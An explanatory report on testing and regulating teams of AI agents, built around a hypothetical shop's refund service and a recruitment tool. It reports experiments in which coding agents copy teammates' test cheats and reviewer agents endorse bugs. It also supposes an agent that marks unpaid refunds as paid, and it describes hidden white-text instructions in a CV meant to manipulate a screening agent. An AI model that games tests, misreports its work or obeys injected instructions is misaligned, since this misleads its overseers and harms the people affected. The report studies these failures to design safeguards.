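Whether agents cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, but Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The shop therefore has to test the version it uses rather than rely on the vendor's general reputation.

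### What a reviewing agent can miss

Many team designs rely on one agent to review the others' work. Vaid's AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but about a third of the agents still cheated after seeing those cheats.

A better design would keep rejected code out of the shared record, although Vaid notes that nobody has yet tested whether this stops the spread. Vaid also recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. For the refund service, the hidden tests could simulate a payment company that takes eleven seconds to answer.

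Reviewers find ordinary bugs harder to spot than code written to trick a test. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), reviewing agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but found the bug in only 56.2%. They rarely ran the code. In one task, every model endorsed the same bug because a code comment and the change description both described the code as working correctly. The shop's tester agent should run the refund code and ignore the engineer agent's account of it.

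Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the earlier figure that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a second, larger set of models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded others, it overrated models weaker than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same error.

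Shared training data is a likely cause. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It names overlapping training data as one possible explanation, along with similar training methods and architectures.

Suppose the engineer agent gets 5 features in 100 wrong, and the tester agent misses one fault in five when it reviews code from unrelated models. If it missed faults in the engineer agent's code at the same rate, one faulty feature would get through. If it shared the engineer agent's blind spots and missed three faults in five, three would get through. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without an outside specification can only check the code against itself, which is another reason for the head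 of payments to approve the amounts to test.

Using a different model for the review can help too. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, which still left more than 40% undetected. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using two different models.

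### Testing the refund team

The shop's test has to cover the agents, their channels and the software around them together. It could proceed in five steps.

1. Assemble the configuration that will go live, with the same models, prompts, permissions, shared memory file and release software. The simulated payment company must be able to answer late, refuse a payment or lose an answer.
2. Start with a few small jobs in a closed environment that has invented customers and no route to the internet or to real money. Confirm that the stop signal ends every agent and helper before giving the team larger jobs.
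3. Put faults into the handoffs and record which constraint, if any, catches each one.
4. Run many rounds and keep the shared memory between them. A single round would have shown Vaid's networks at 11% cheating, well short of the 30% they later reached.
5. Repeat the tests after every change of model or prompt. Reid and colleagues warn that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, and in Vaid's study one added sentence about acceptance was enough to start the cheating.

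For the third step, *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on agent teams, describes two useful tools. AgentAsk sorts handoff failures into four kinds, and AEGIS turns categories of failure into errors that software can insert automatically. The shop could write a separate test for each of AgentAsk's four kinds of failure.

| Kind of handoff failure | Fault to insert | What should happen |
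|---|---|---|
| Data gap | Remove the refund limit from the requirements | The form check stops the work |
| Referential drift | Use "order" to mean a single payment in the design | The head of payments notices it in the architect agent's stated interpretation |
| Signal corruption | Change the limit from $50 to $500 | Comparison with the approved figure stops the work |
| Capability gap | Ask the tester agent to test a payment company it can't reach | The agent reports that it can't, and the release waits |

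The testers should also disable one safeguard at a time. Otherwise, if the form check catches the missing limit, they won't learn whether the runtime check would have caught it. They should decide before each run what counts as a failure, or they may excuse a strange result because the finished service appears to work.

### How many clean runs are enough

If the system's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of completing 300 test runs without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the shop sees no failures in 300 runs, it can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower ones. At 2,000 refunds a month, a failure rate just under 1% could still mean almost 20 wrong payments. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives the approximate upper limit, so ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. A single failure in 300 runs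 would raise the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation holds only if the runs are independent and resemble live use. If the payment company is slow on one payment in 500, there is a 55% chance that none of 300 ordinary test payments will be slow, and the double refund will stay hidden. The testers should therefore make the payment company slow on purpose in additional runs and report those results separately.

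One run of the five-agent team also counts as one test, not five, because the agents influence each other. A series of runs that share a memory file likewise counts as one test, since one false note could affect them all. If the shop replaces the model behind the engineer agent after 300 clean runs, the count restarts at zero.

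## Comparing the design with the EU AI Act

The shop decides for itself how many clean test runs the refund service needs, but EU law sets the standard for some uses of AI. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the companies behind certain systems to keep records, provide for human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and security. A well-designed agent team already does some of this. But the duties depend on what an AI system is for, so the shop can have almost no duties when its five agents do one job and many when the same agents do another.

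### How the Act covers agents

The Act has no separate category for AI agents. It regulates AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence their surroundings. The refund team fits this definition because it infers from one paragraph what documents and code to produce. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* concludes that the Act's definitions are enough to cover agents.

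An agent usually runs on a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks. Nannini and colleagues point out that the law then treats the model and the agent separately, often with a different company responsible for each. The model's developer has to document its abilities and limits. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer also has to assess and reduce that risk. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it is classified as posing systemic risk. These duties fall on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, not on the shop.

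The shop's duties depend on the system's intended purpose. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed duties for high-risk systems. It requires transparency for systems that interact with people or generate content, and sets no specific duties for most others. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its purpose is on a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment and education.

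Providers define a system's intended purpose through their instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid the high-risk classification by keeping that purpose vague. If a provider sold a five-agent team for any office task without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the team would count as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the provider's advertisements showed the agents ranking job applicants.

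### Several agents as one system

Under the draft, the European Commission would also classify cooperating agents as a single AI system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. This includes agents that coordinate through linked actions. A company therefore couldn't escape the high-risk rules by splitting a decision into steps that each look harmless. A component can be excluded only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't materially influence the decision.

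Adding human oversight doesn't by itself change a system's classification either. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider can't use it to avoid the other duties. It is relevant to classification only as evidence that the system does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task.

These guidelines are still a draft, which the Commission published in May 2026. According to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, the consultation closed on July 23 and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. It had not announced one by early December. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from the Commission's reading.

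### One design, two jobs

Suppose the shop next asks the five agents to build a tool for hiring warehouse staff. The team keeps the same roles, forms and permissions, and the staff engineer still approves the code. The tool has three agents of its own. The first extracts work history from CVs and puts it in a database. The second scores the applicants and sends the best 20 to a recruiter. The third schedules interviews with the people the recruiter chooses.

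The scoring agent makes the tool high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment*, a collection of examples, classifies ranking tools as high-risk even when recruiters can override them, because the scores are a main input to the decision. It treats organising CVs and scheduling interviews as narrow tasks that can be exempt. The extracting agent would probably lose that exemption because its output feeds the scores. If it misread eight years of experience as one, the applicant would rank lower. The scheduling agent could probably keep the exemption, since it acts only after the recruiter has chosen.

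The refund service pays according to fixed rules, so it probably isn't an AI system under the EU AI Act. The five agents that wrote it are AI systems, but writing payment software isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Nannini and colleagues find that only the Act's transparency rules usually apply to coding agents, and the same goes for customer-service agents that pay refunds, unless they feed into credit or insurance decisions.

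| | Refund service | Applicant-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Team that builds it | Five agents with structured handoffs and human approval of the code | The same |
| Status of the finished software | Probably not an AI system | High-risk AI system |
| Records | The shop decides what to log | Automatic logs, which the shop keeps for at least six months |
| Human oversight | The shop decides | People who can understand, override and stop the tool |
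| Accuracy and security | The shop decides, subject to other laws | Suitable levels, which the shop tests and documents |
| Notice to people affected | None under the Act, unless customers deal with an AI system | The shop tells applicants that it uses the tool |
| Data protection law | Applies to customers' data | Applies to applicants' data, with limits on fully automated decisions |

The shop would be both provider and deployer of the screening tool, because it has the tool built and uses it under its own name.

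The double refunds don't fall under the high-risk rules because the Act classifies systems by their risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not by how likely a bug is or how much money it could cost. The shop could delete the refund team's logs and let the engineer agent approve its own code without breaking those rules, although it might breach other laws or lose a lawsuit.

### What applies in December 2026

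The high-risk duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, postponed them. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the EU Council's final approval in June. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | What begins to apply |
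|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Transparency duties, and enforcement of the rules already in effect |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans added by the Omnibus, and a duty to mark generated content for certain systems that were on the market before August |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including recruitment (originally August 2, 2026) |
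| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally August 2, 2027) |

If the shop started using the screening tool now, it would have almost a year before the high-risk duties began. The Act also exempts systems in use before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. The draft guidelines give the original cut-off, August 2, 2026. The exemption gives companies a reason to describe later changes as minor.

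The transparency duties do apply, so if the shop put an AI chat agent on its refund page, customers would have to be told they were dealing with AI. Nugteren's brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, reports that the Commission's draft guidance on these duties covered exchanges of actions as well as words. Under that draft, if a provider can't tell whether its agent will interact with a person, the agent has to disclose that it is AI wherever such interaction is likely. The Commission published its guidelines on July 20, according to Piñeiro's *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (2026).

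The rules for model developers are also in force, and the Commission has begun to use them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents and how the companies changed their practices afterwards. The shop couldn't demand such answers from its supplier unless their contract allowed it.

Technical standards are further behind. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the matching duties. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in 2023, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, covers how a provider organises its work and took effect on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The European Parliament describes the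 others as still in development in October, so the shop has no recognised standard yet for what an agent's log must contain or how a person should oversee a chain of agents.

### What the framework can supply

The provider of a recruitment tool normally carries out the assessment itself, and a national authority can check it later. The table shows how much the framework behind the screening tool could help with five parts of that assessment.

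| Part of the Act | What a framework can supply | What it can't supply | Evidence an assessor would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | An automatic log of messages, tool use and versions | Logs held by other companies | One rejected applicant's case, from CV to score |
| Human oversight | Approval points, a view of the evidence and a stop signal | A reviewer with enough time, training and authority | Override rates, results with planted errors and a timed test of the stop signal |
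| Accuracy and security | Runtime checks, narrow permissions and repeatable tests | A definition of a good applicant | Test results for the whole tool and for different groups of applicants |
| Information for deployers | A list of agents, models, tools and permissions | Knowledge of how the agents behave in untested combinations | Instructions that state known limits and missing tests |
| Substantial modification | Fixed versions and a log of every change | A legal judgement on whether a change matters | A list of changes planned at the assessment, with test results after each |

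Records are the easiest of the five for software to supply. But a log showing that the scoring agent gave an applicant 41 out of 100 is little use unless it also includes the extracted work history the agent relied on. The assessor would want to pick a case at random and follow it through all three agents.

Accuracy is harder to demonstrate. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) argues that the Act's idea of accuracy assumes a correct answer, which many agents' tasks lack. With the screening tool, the shop can check whether the first agent copied employment dates correctly, but it can't look up the correct score for an applicant. It could compare the tool's scores with those of experienced recruiters, though the recruiters may share the same bias.

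Gardhouse and Oueslati also criticise the Act's list of attacks, which includes familiar threats such as corrupted training data but omits instructions hidden in material an agent reads. An applicant could add a line in white text telling the tool to rank that CV first. If the extracting agent could pass on only dates, job titles and qualifications, the instruction would be less likely to reach the scoring agent. The extracting agent might still obey it and invent a qualification. The shop should therefore test the tool with such CVs, even though the Act doesn't list this attack.

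### Which step needs a person

The Act requires effective human oversight but doesn't specify which step in a long chain needs a person. Suppose 200 people apply and the recruiter reads only the 20 CVs that the tool selects. The recruiter approves every invitation, but nobody reads the other 180 CVs, so in effect the tool rejects those applicants on its own.

The recruiter could also read a random 18 of the 180. As with the refund team's messages, a sample could reveal a fault, but most of the people harmed by faulty scoring would still miss their interviews unless someone then reviewed all 180.

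Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the Act's "stop button" requirement treats halting as straightforward, although agents may already have done things that nobody can undo. For the screening tool, a sensible point for approval is before the rejection emails go out. The shop would have to choose that point itself, because neither the Act nor a recognised standard specifies it.

Hacker and Holweg propose moving oversight to the orchestration layer, the software that divides the work and decides which agent acts next. This would suit the screening tool well because every score passes through that layer. One rule there could hold all rejections until a person had reviewed a sample, and one command could pause all three agents. Reviewers would no longer have to approve each agent's steps separately.

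The layer would need firm rules of its own. If the orchestrator were a language model, like LATTE's lead agent, another model would choose which steps to check. A fixed program would be more dependable, but it could still miss one agent influencing another through a shared file. It also couldn't control another company's agents, which may run under a different orchestrator or none.

### When several firms supply the agents

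Suppose the shop buys the extracting agent from a company that sells it for sorting invoices, buys the scoring agent elsewhere, and connects them for use in recruitment. Under the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The shop would therefore take on these duties, even though it can't see how the supplier trained or tested the extracting agent.

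The Act partly addresses this by requiring component suppliers to agree in writing to give the provider the information and access it needs. But it exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models, so frameworks such as MetaGPT and AutoGen would be exempt. The shop would then have to document the framework's behaviour itself. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, which may clarify these roles.

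Nugteren, who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, sees a similar gap in procurement, where deployers have no standard way to specify how an agent should log its exchanges or behave alongside other agents, or to verify afterwards that it does. The brief recommends templates for these requirements and a division of responsibility based on what each company can see. Model developers would document known behaviour between agents and state when they had not tested it, while system providers and deployers would test the combinations of agents they use.

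After an incident, the evidence could reach different authorities, because developers of general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. Each company also sees only its own logs. Nugteren therefore wants joint investigations, identifiers that show which agents took part, and a way for researchers and users to report failures. These measures matter less for the refund team's internal work, where one shop controls every agent, than they would if a customer's shopping agent helped cause a loss.

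### Behaviour that changes after the assessment

The Act treats a change as a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee it in the original assessment and it affects compliance. The system then needs a new assessment. This works well for a new software version, which arrives on a known date. But suppose the scoring agent keeps notes on which applicants the recruiter chooses. After six months, those notes might lead it to favour people from two local employers, even though nobody has changed the code or the model.

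Nugteren asks for guidance on when this kind of gradual learning becomes a substantial modification. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements. That conclusion doesn't rule out every agent with a memory, because design can make much of the change traceable. The shop could save each version of the notes and score the same 100 invented CVs every week. If the ranking changed by more than a limit set at the assessment, the software would restore the earlier notes and alert someone.

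The shop would still have to choose the limit, and a fixed set of CVs could miss a bias that affects only a few applicants. An extension like MetaGPT's, in which agents rewrite their own constraint prompts between projects, would be harder to defend. The shop would at least have to approve each new prompt and repeat the tests before using it.

### Collusion, miscoordination and proposals for new rules

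The Act's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to developers' duties, mentions risks between agents. According to Nugteren, it lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies developers must evaluate, and its safety measures include techniques for safe ecosystems of agents. It also lists tool use and interaction with other AI systems as relevant capabilities.

Nugteren objects that testing one model for such tendencies can't reveal behaviour that appears only when models interact. Nugteren cites an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for each model alone. The models are now very old, and the experiment tested deliberate misuse of model combinations, so it doesn't show how often ordinary teams of models fail by accident. Gardhouse and Oueslati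 add that the code gives no guidance on how to reduce risks between agents or whether model developers are responsible for those risks.

The Commission's view that existing definitions suffice doesn't contradict these criticisms, because the definitions determine whether the Act covers an agent, while the critics mostly ask what a provider must do to comply. The critics differ more clearly on classification. Nugteren wants the Commission to consider adding agents above certain levels of autonomy or capability to the high-risk list, whatever their purpose. Under the brief's approach, classification would depend on whether an agent can act without a fresh instruction and how sensitive its tools are.

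Such a rule could apply to the refund team. The engineer agent reads the log of failed refunds every morning and starts repairs without a new request, which would count towards a high-risk classification, though its lack of access to the live payment account would count against one. The shop's choice of permissions could then affect its legal duties, whereas under the current list the team stays outside the high-risk rules whatever access it has.

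The European Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". On November 16, 2026, members of the Act's Advisory Forum discussed two subjects on which the AI Office might seek their advice, AI agents and AI companions, according to the Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

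## Duties set by other governments and regulators

Authorities outside the EU have written about agents more directly than the AI Act does, but mostly in guidance that companies are free to ignore. Older laws on consumers, data and finance bind a business whether people or agents do its work, so it may lose money under a law that never mentions agent teams.

### Existing law in the United Kingdom

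The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so its regulators apply laws they already enforce. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is responsible for consumer law, and under its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is as responsible for an agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. The guidance isn't legally binding, but the law it explains is, according to the law firm RPC's summary, *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). Fines for breaking that law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

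The CMA gives the example of an agent that processes refund requests. The business should design it around customers' statutory rights and the business's own terms, such as a longer returns period. Someone with suitable experience should regularly check that the agent's decisions use the right time limits and amounts. The shop's refund service is ordinary software without an agent, but the same consumer law would protect its UK customers.

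The guidance mostly sets results and leaves the design to the business. If an agent isn't complying, the CMA suggests quickly refining its prompts or workflows. A better prompt may not be enough, since putting a written policy in the prompt didn't reduce violations in the negotiations that Shi and colleagues simulated. The guidance covers only agents that serve customers and doesn't discuss agents that pass work to one another. The shop could learn its duties to customers from the guidance, but not how to keep its five agents from misreading those duties as they pass work along.

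The CMA coordinates with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator (ICO) through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of October 30, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents. It therefore addresses the customer's shopping agent, not the team that wrote the refund service.

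On November 16 the four regulators sent ministers a letter, which the DRCF also published, saying what they expect of companies that launch such agents. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that companies' engagement had "not been consistently early or open". Loosemore adds that nobody senior in government has published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. Neither the statement nor the letter is a new law, so a company's duties still come from the laws these regulators enforce.

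The ICO doesn't accept autonomy as "an excuse for poor compliance", according to its official Richard Nevinson (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The regulator also made enquiries in October, after the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, and issued a call for evidence on agentic AI. Companies don't have to respond to the call, but they must comply with data protection law, and the regulator could use the responses to decide where to enforce it.

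The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits and has described good and poor practice. The shop isn't a financial firm, but its payment company probably is, and may pass these limits on to the shop through their contract.

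The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper meant to encourage debate, discusses interaction between agents. The law firm Ashurst highlights what the paper calls the "many hands" problem, in which model providers, system providers and deployers share responsibility and it becomes harder to say who is accountable as their systems interact and errors spread. Several regulators may also be involved. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) repeats the paper's example of a retail assistant that could concern all four DRCF regulators at once, and Ashurst warns that their expectations may be inconsistent.

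Companies have asked UK regulators for outcome-based rules tied to levels of autonomy, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). Such rules would remain usable when designs change, as happened when newer systems dropped MetaGPT's five job titles. But they would do little to help a company that has never run a team of agents choose its controls.

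### Singapore's design advice

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government body for the digital industry, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which consists largely of advice on how to design and run agents. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's January announcement, called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. Following it is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

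The version published in May drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and added a discussion of risks between agents. It describes three arrangements: agents that work one after another (like the refund team), agents under a supervising agent, and swarms that work at the same time and hand tasks to each other as needed. In one example of conflict, which could easily occur at the shop, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. It also warns of "agent sprawl", where a company creates so many agents that nobody manages them centrally. IMDA doesn't claim that all these risks are new in kind, since researchers are still studying that question.

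IMDA generally prefers limits enforced by software to instructions in a prompt. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, access controls should make the tool unavailable. If it has to follow a procedure, developers should build the sequence into the workflow. Agents should communicate in structured formats rather than free text, and have limited access to shared memory. In 2023, Hong and colleagues gave MetaGPT a fixed sequence and a set of required documents to get better code. In 2026, IMDA recommends similar features as safety controls. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to define in rules, such as harmful content, where a model may be the better check.

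IMDA advises that a person approve actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, and it counts payments as irreversible. If the approver is unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default. AutoGen's basic two-agent example had an approval point but fell short of this advice, because the proposed code ran if the person entered nothing.

IMDA's case studies of companies applying the framework include Dayos, an automation company that uses an agent for internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer has to approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to permissions and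 releases to live systems. Under the same three tiers, the refund team could fix a spelling mistake on the order page by itself, would need approval to change a refund rule, and could never release code.

In another case, the data privacy company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer, and secure hardware outside the agent blocks any action beyond the limits. The shop's refund ceiling would work similarly. Neither company reports how often its controls failed or how many mistakes they prevented, so the cases show that companies can follow the advice, but not how much safer it makes agents.

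IMDA suggests that minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, can get a lighter review than a new model. This looks risky for agent teams, because in Vaid's experiments, adding one sentence to the instructions led many more agents to cheat. The shop should therefore rerun its tests even after a small change in wording.

IMDA also acknowledges that current identity systems can't handle some things agents do, such as acting for several people with different permissions or starting other agents. For now, it recommends that agents generally not be allowed to transfer their authority. Taken literally, this would stop the engineer agent from passing even a narrow permission to a helper, so the shop would have to grant each helper's permissions separately.

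### Security advice from the Five Eyes

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, are more cautious. On May 1 they published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which only gives recommendations. ASD's ACSC, the cyber security centre at Australia's signals intelligence agency, led the work. The guidance addresses organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agentic systems, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), so it covers a framework's makers as well as the shop. *Interagency AI agent guidance risks and best practices*, by the law firm Reed Smith, describes the guidance's focus as several agents working together, each with its own model, tools, permissions and memory.

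*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends never giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and using them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The agencies also want organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including eliminating processes that add little value. A July notice from Australia's signals agency, ASD (2026), mentions live monitoring, alerts, logs and ways to halt agents. The advice therefore limits both how agents are designed and which jobs they should do at all.

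The shop could hardly follow that last limit exactly, because its agents write payment software and one of them reads a log of customers' failed refund requests. Even if the agents can't reach the live payment account, the code they write can. IMDA would let the shop decide whether the remaining risk was tolerable. Under the Five Eyes advice, the shop should probably buy the service or have a programmer write it. A framework's design can't settle whether to use agents, because the framework comes into use only after someone has made that decision.

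### Voluntary commitments and state law in the United States

The US agencies CISA and the NSA helped write the Five Eyes guidance, so US companies have official advice on agents that work together. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary and addresses large AI companies rather than businesses that use their products. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

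None of these measures specifically addresses interaction between agents. The standards could still cover it, and the unplanned channel in the OpenAI incident is a good reason to include it. The requirements for safety teams and auditors apply to the organisation rather than to the design of its agents. A framework can prepare records for an auditor but can't ensure the auditor's independence.

A draft Senate bill would require AI agents that act for consumers to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", which roughly means protecting the user's interests. The requirement would cover an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards, according to *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a June summary from Senator Warner's office. The bill describes how the agent should treat its user but doesn't specify how to build such an agent. Loyalty to the user also wouldn't necessarily protect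 a shop from an agent set up to obtain the largest possible refund.

State law already applies to agents. California's AB 316 bars companies from arguing in court that their AI caused a harm autonomously, which gives legal force to much the same point as Nevinson's remark. It applies in the same way whether a system has one agent or several, and requires no particular design. California's SB 53, as adopted in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It mainly requires disclosure, and doesn't prescribe how agents should communicate.

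### General AI laws in South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, binds companies that develop AI or use it in their products and services. Like the EU's law, it sets duties for transparency and for "high-impact" uses such as hiring and health care, and it has no separate category for agents. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, bind companies that offer such services to the public and make them responsible for the content. They exempt companies that use the technology without offering it to the public, so a team of coding agents used inside a Chinese company would mostly fall outside them. China's measures aren't specific to agents either, although regulators in both countries can issue more detailed guidance or standards.

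### Framework features in official texts

The designers of the early frameworks would recognize much of this advice. The table shows which of their design choices appear in the official texts and what people should add, according to those texts.

| Feature of the frameworks | How official texts take it up | What people have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | IMDA recommends narrow tasks with separate permissions | A person or department accountable for each agent, and a central register of all agents |
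| Approval points | IMDA places them before high-stakes and irreversible actions | Reviewers who know the subject, and audits of how often and how quickly they approve |
| Limits | IMDA prefers access controls to prompts, and the Five Eyes agencies oppose unrestricted access | A decision about which tasks are too risky for agents |
| Logs | IMDA wants records of failures that nobody can delete, and ASD suggests recording actions and outcomes | Someone with the time and authority to act on them |
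| Tests | IMDA recommends testing agents individually and together, including what happens when an attacker takes over one of them | A decision about which results are good enough for release |

Frameworks help least when another company's agent is involved. IMDA warns that such interactions are harder to test when a company can't see inside the other system. It advises companies to ask that suppliers disclose what their agents can do, log tool use and give each agent its own credentials. If a supplier won't, IMDA advises restricting access to sensitive data. The shop can put these requests in a supplier's contract, but it has no contract with whoever built a guest customer's shopping agent.

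## Deciding what design can do and what outside rules must add

The shop's software and contracts don't cover a guest customer's shopping agent, so any duties on that agent have to come from outside the shop. For the shop's own team of agents, a regulator drafting rules has to decide, duty by duty, whether a design constraint can replace a legal rule. A company faces the same decision when it argues that its software already does what a proposed law would require.

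### Where design beats a legal rule

The law mostly acts after harm has occurred. If the refund service pays a customer $30 too little, the customer can complain and eventually sue, but few people go to court over $30. A check at the point of payment can correct the amount before any money moves, and it works as fast as the agents do. At 2,000 refunds a month, an inspector who reads 20 sees 1% of them, while the check covers them all and leaves a record of each that the inspector can use later.

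Design can also change faster than law. If the shop learns on Monday that customers are getting past the refund ceiling by splitting their claims, it can have a new check running on Tuesday. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but its duties for recruitment tools won't apply until December 2027. If a legislature had written MetaGPT's five job titles into law in 2023, that law would now regulate a design used mainly for research.

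All this assumes that software enforces the constraint. An instruction in a prompt also applies before harm occurs and in every run, but written bans had little effect in the experiments on market collusion and price negotiation.

### What design leaves in the builder's hands

The shop can drop a check as quickly as it can tighten one. Early framework designers chose roles and formats mainly for performance, so they had no reason to keep them once another design performed better. MetaGPT's required documents were dropped for this reason, although they would have helped an investigator.

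The builder's incentives depend on who loses money when the design fails. The double refunds cost the shop money, so it will want to fix them. Suppose the engineer agent replaces the retry rule with one that gives up after ten seconds and marks the refund as paid. If the payment company is slow on one payment in 500, four customers a month don't get their refunds. At $30 each, the shop keeps $120 a month that it owes them. This fault is about as easy to repair as the first one, but the shop has less reason to look for it, and its records list the missing refunds as paid.

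Those four customers can't inspect the code or the logs. If the fault lies in how the shop's and the payment company's systems work together, neither company can see all of it. Reid and colleagues found that markets and voluntary standards leave some gaps in coordination between organisations. Their study excludes cases in which people break the governance they have agreed to. That is a sensible limit for a technical study, but those cases are a large part of why regulation exists.

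Finally, no constraint pays the four customers. A check that stops the next failure does nothing about the $120.

Defenders of design can answer some of these points with more design. The shop could let the payment company control the refund ceiling, publish signed test results, and set aside money for claims. But each of these measures works by giving an outsider some power, and the shop is free to refuse. Self-interest may be enough to make a builder agree if failures cost it money, but if other people bear the losses, something else has to make it agree.

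### Rules made by technology

In the 1990s, lawyers debated whether technical design could govern the internet. Reidenberg (1998), in *Lex Informatica*, argued that technical capabilities and design choices, as well as governments, impose rules on the people who use a network. Even a user's settings become local default rules. AutoGen's treatment of a skipped request for human input is a rule of this kind. Reidenberg wanted policymakers to understand, recognise and encourage such rules rather than leave them alone.

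According to Katyal (2022), Reidenberg's theory became the foundation of Lawrence Lessig's book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. Grimmelmann (2005) summarizes the book as claiming that decisions about the internet's technical future will have the force of law, even though they conflict with many of our assumptions about law.

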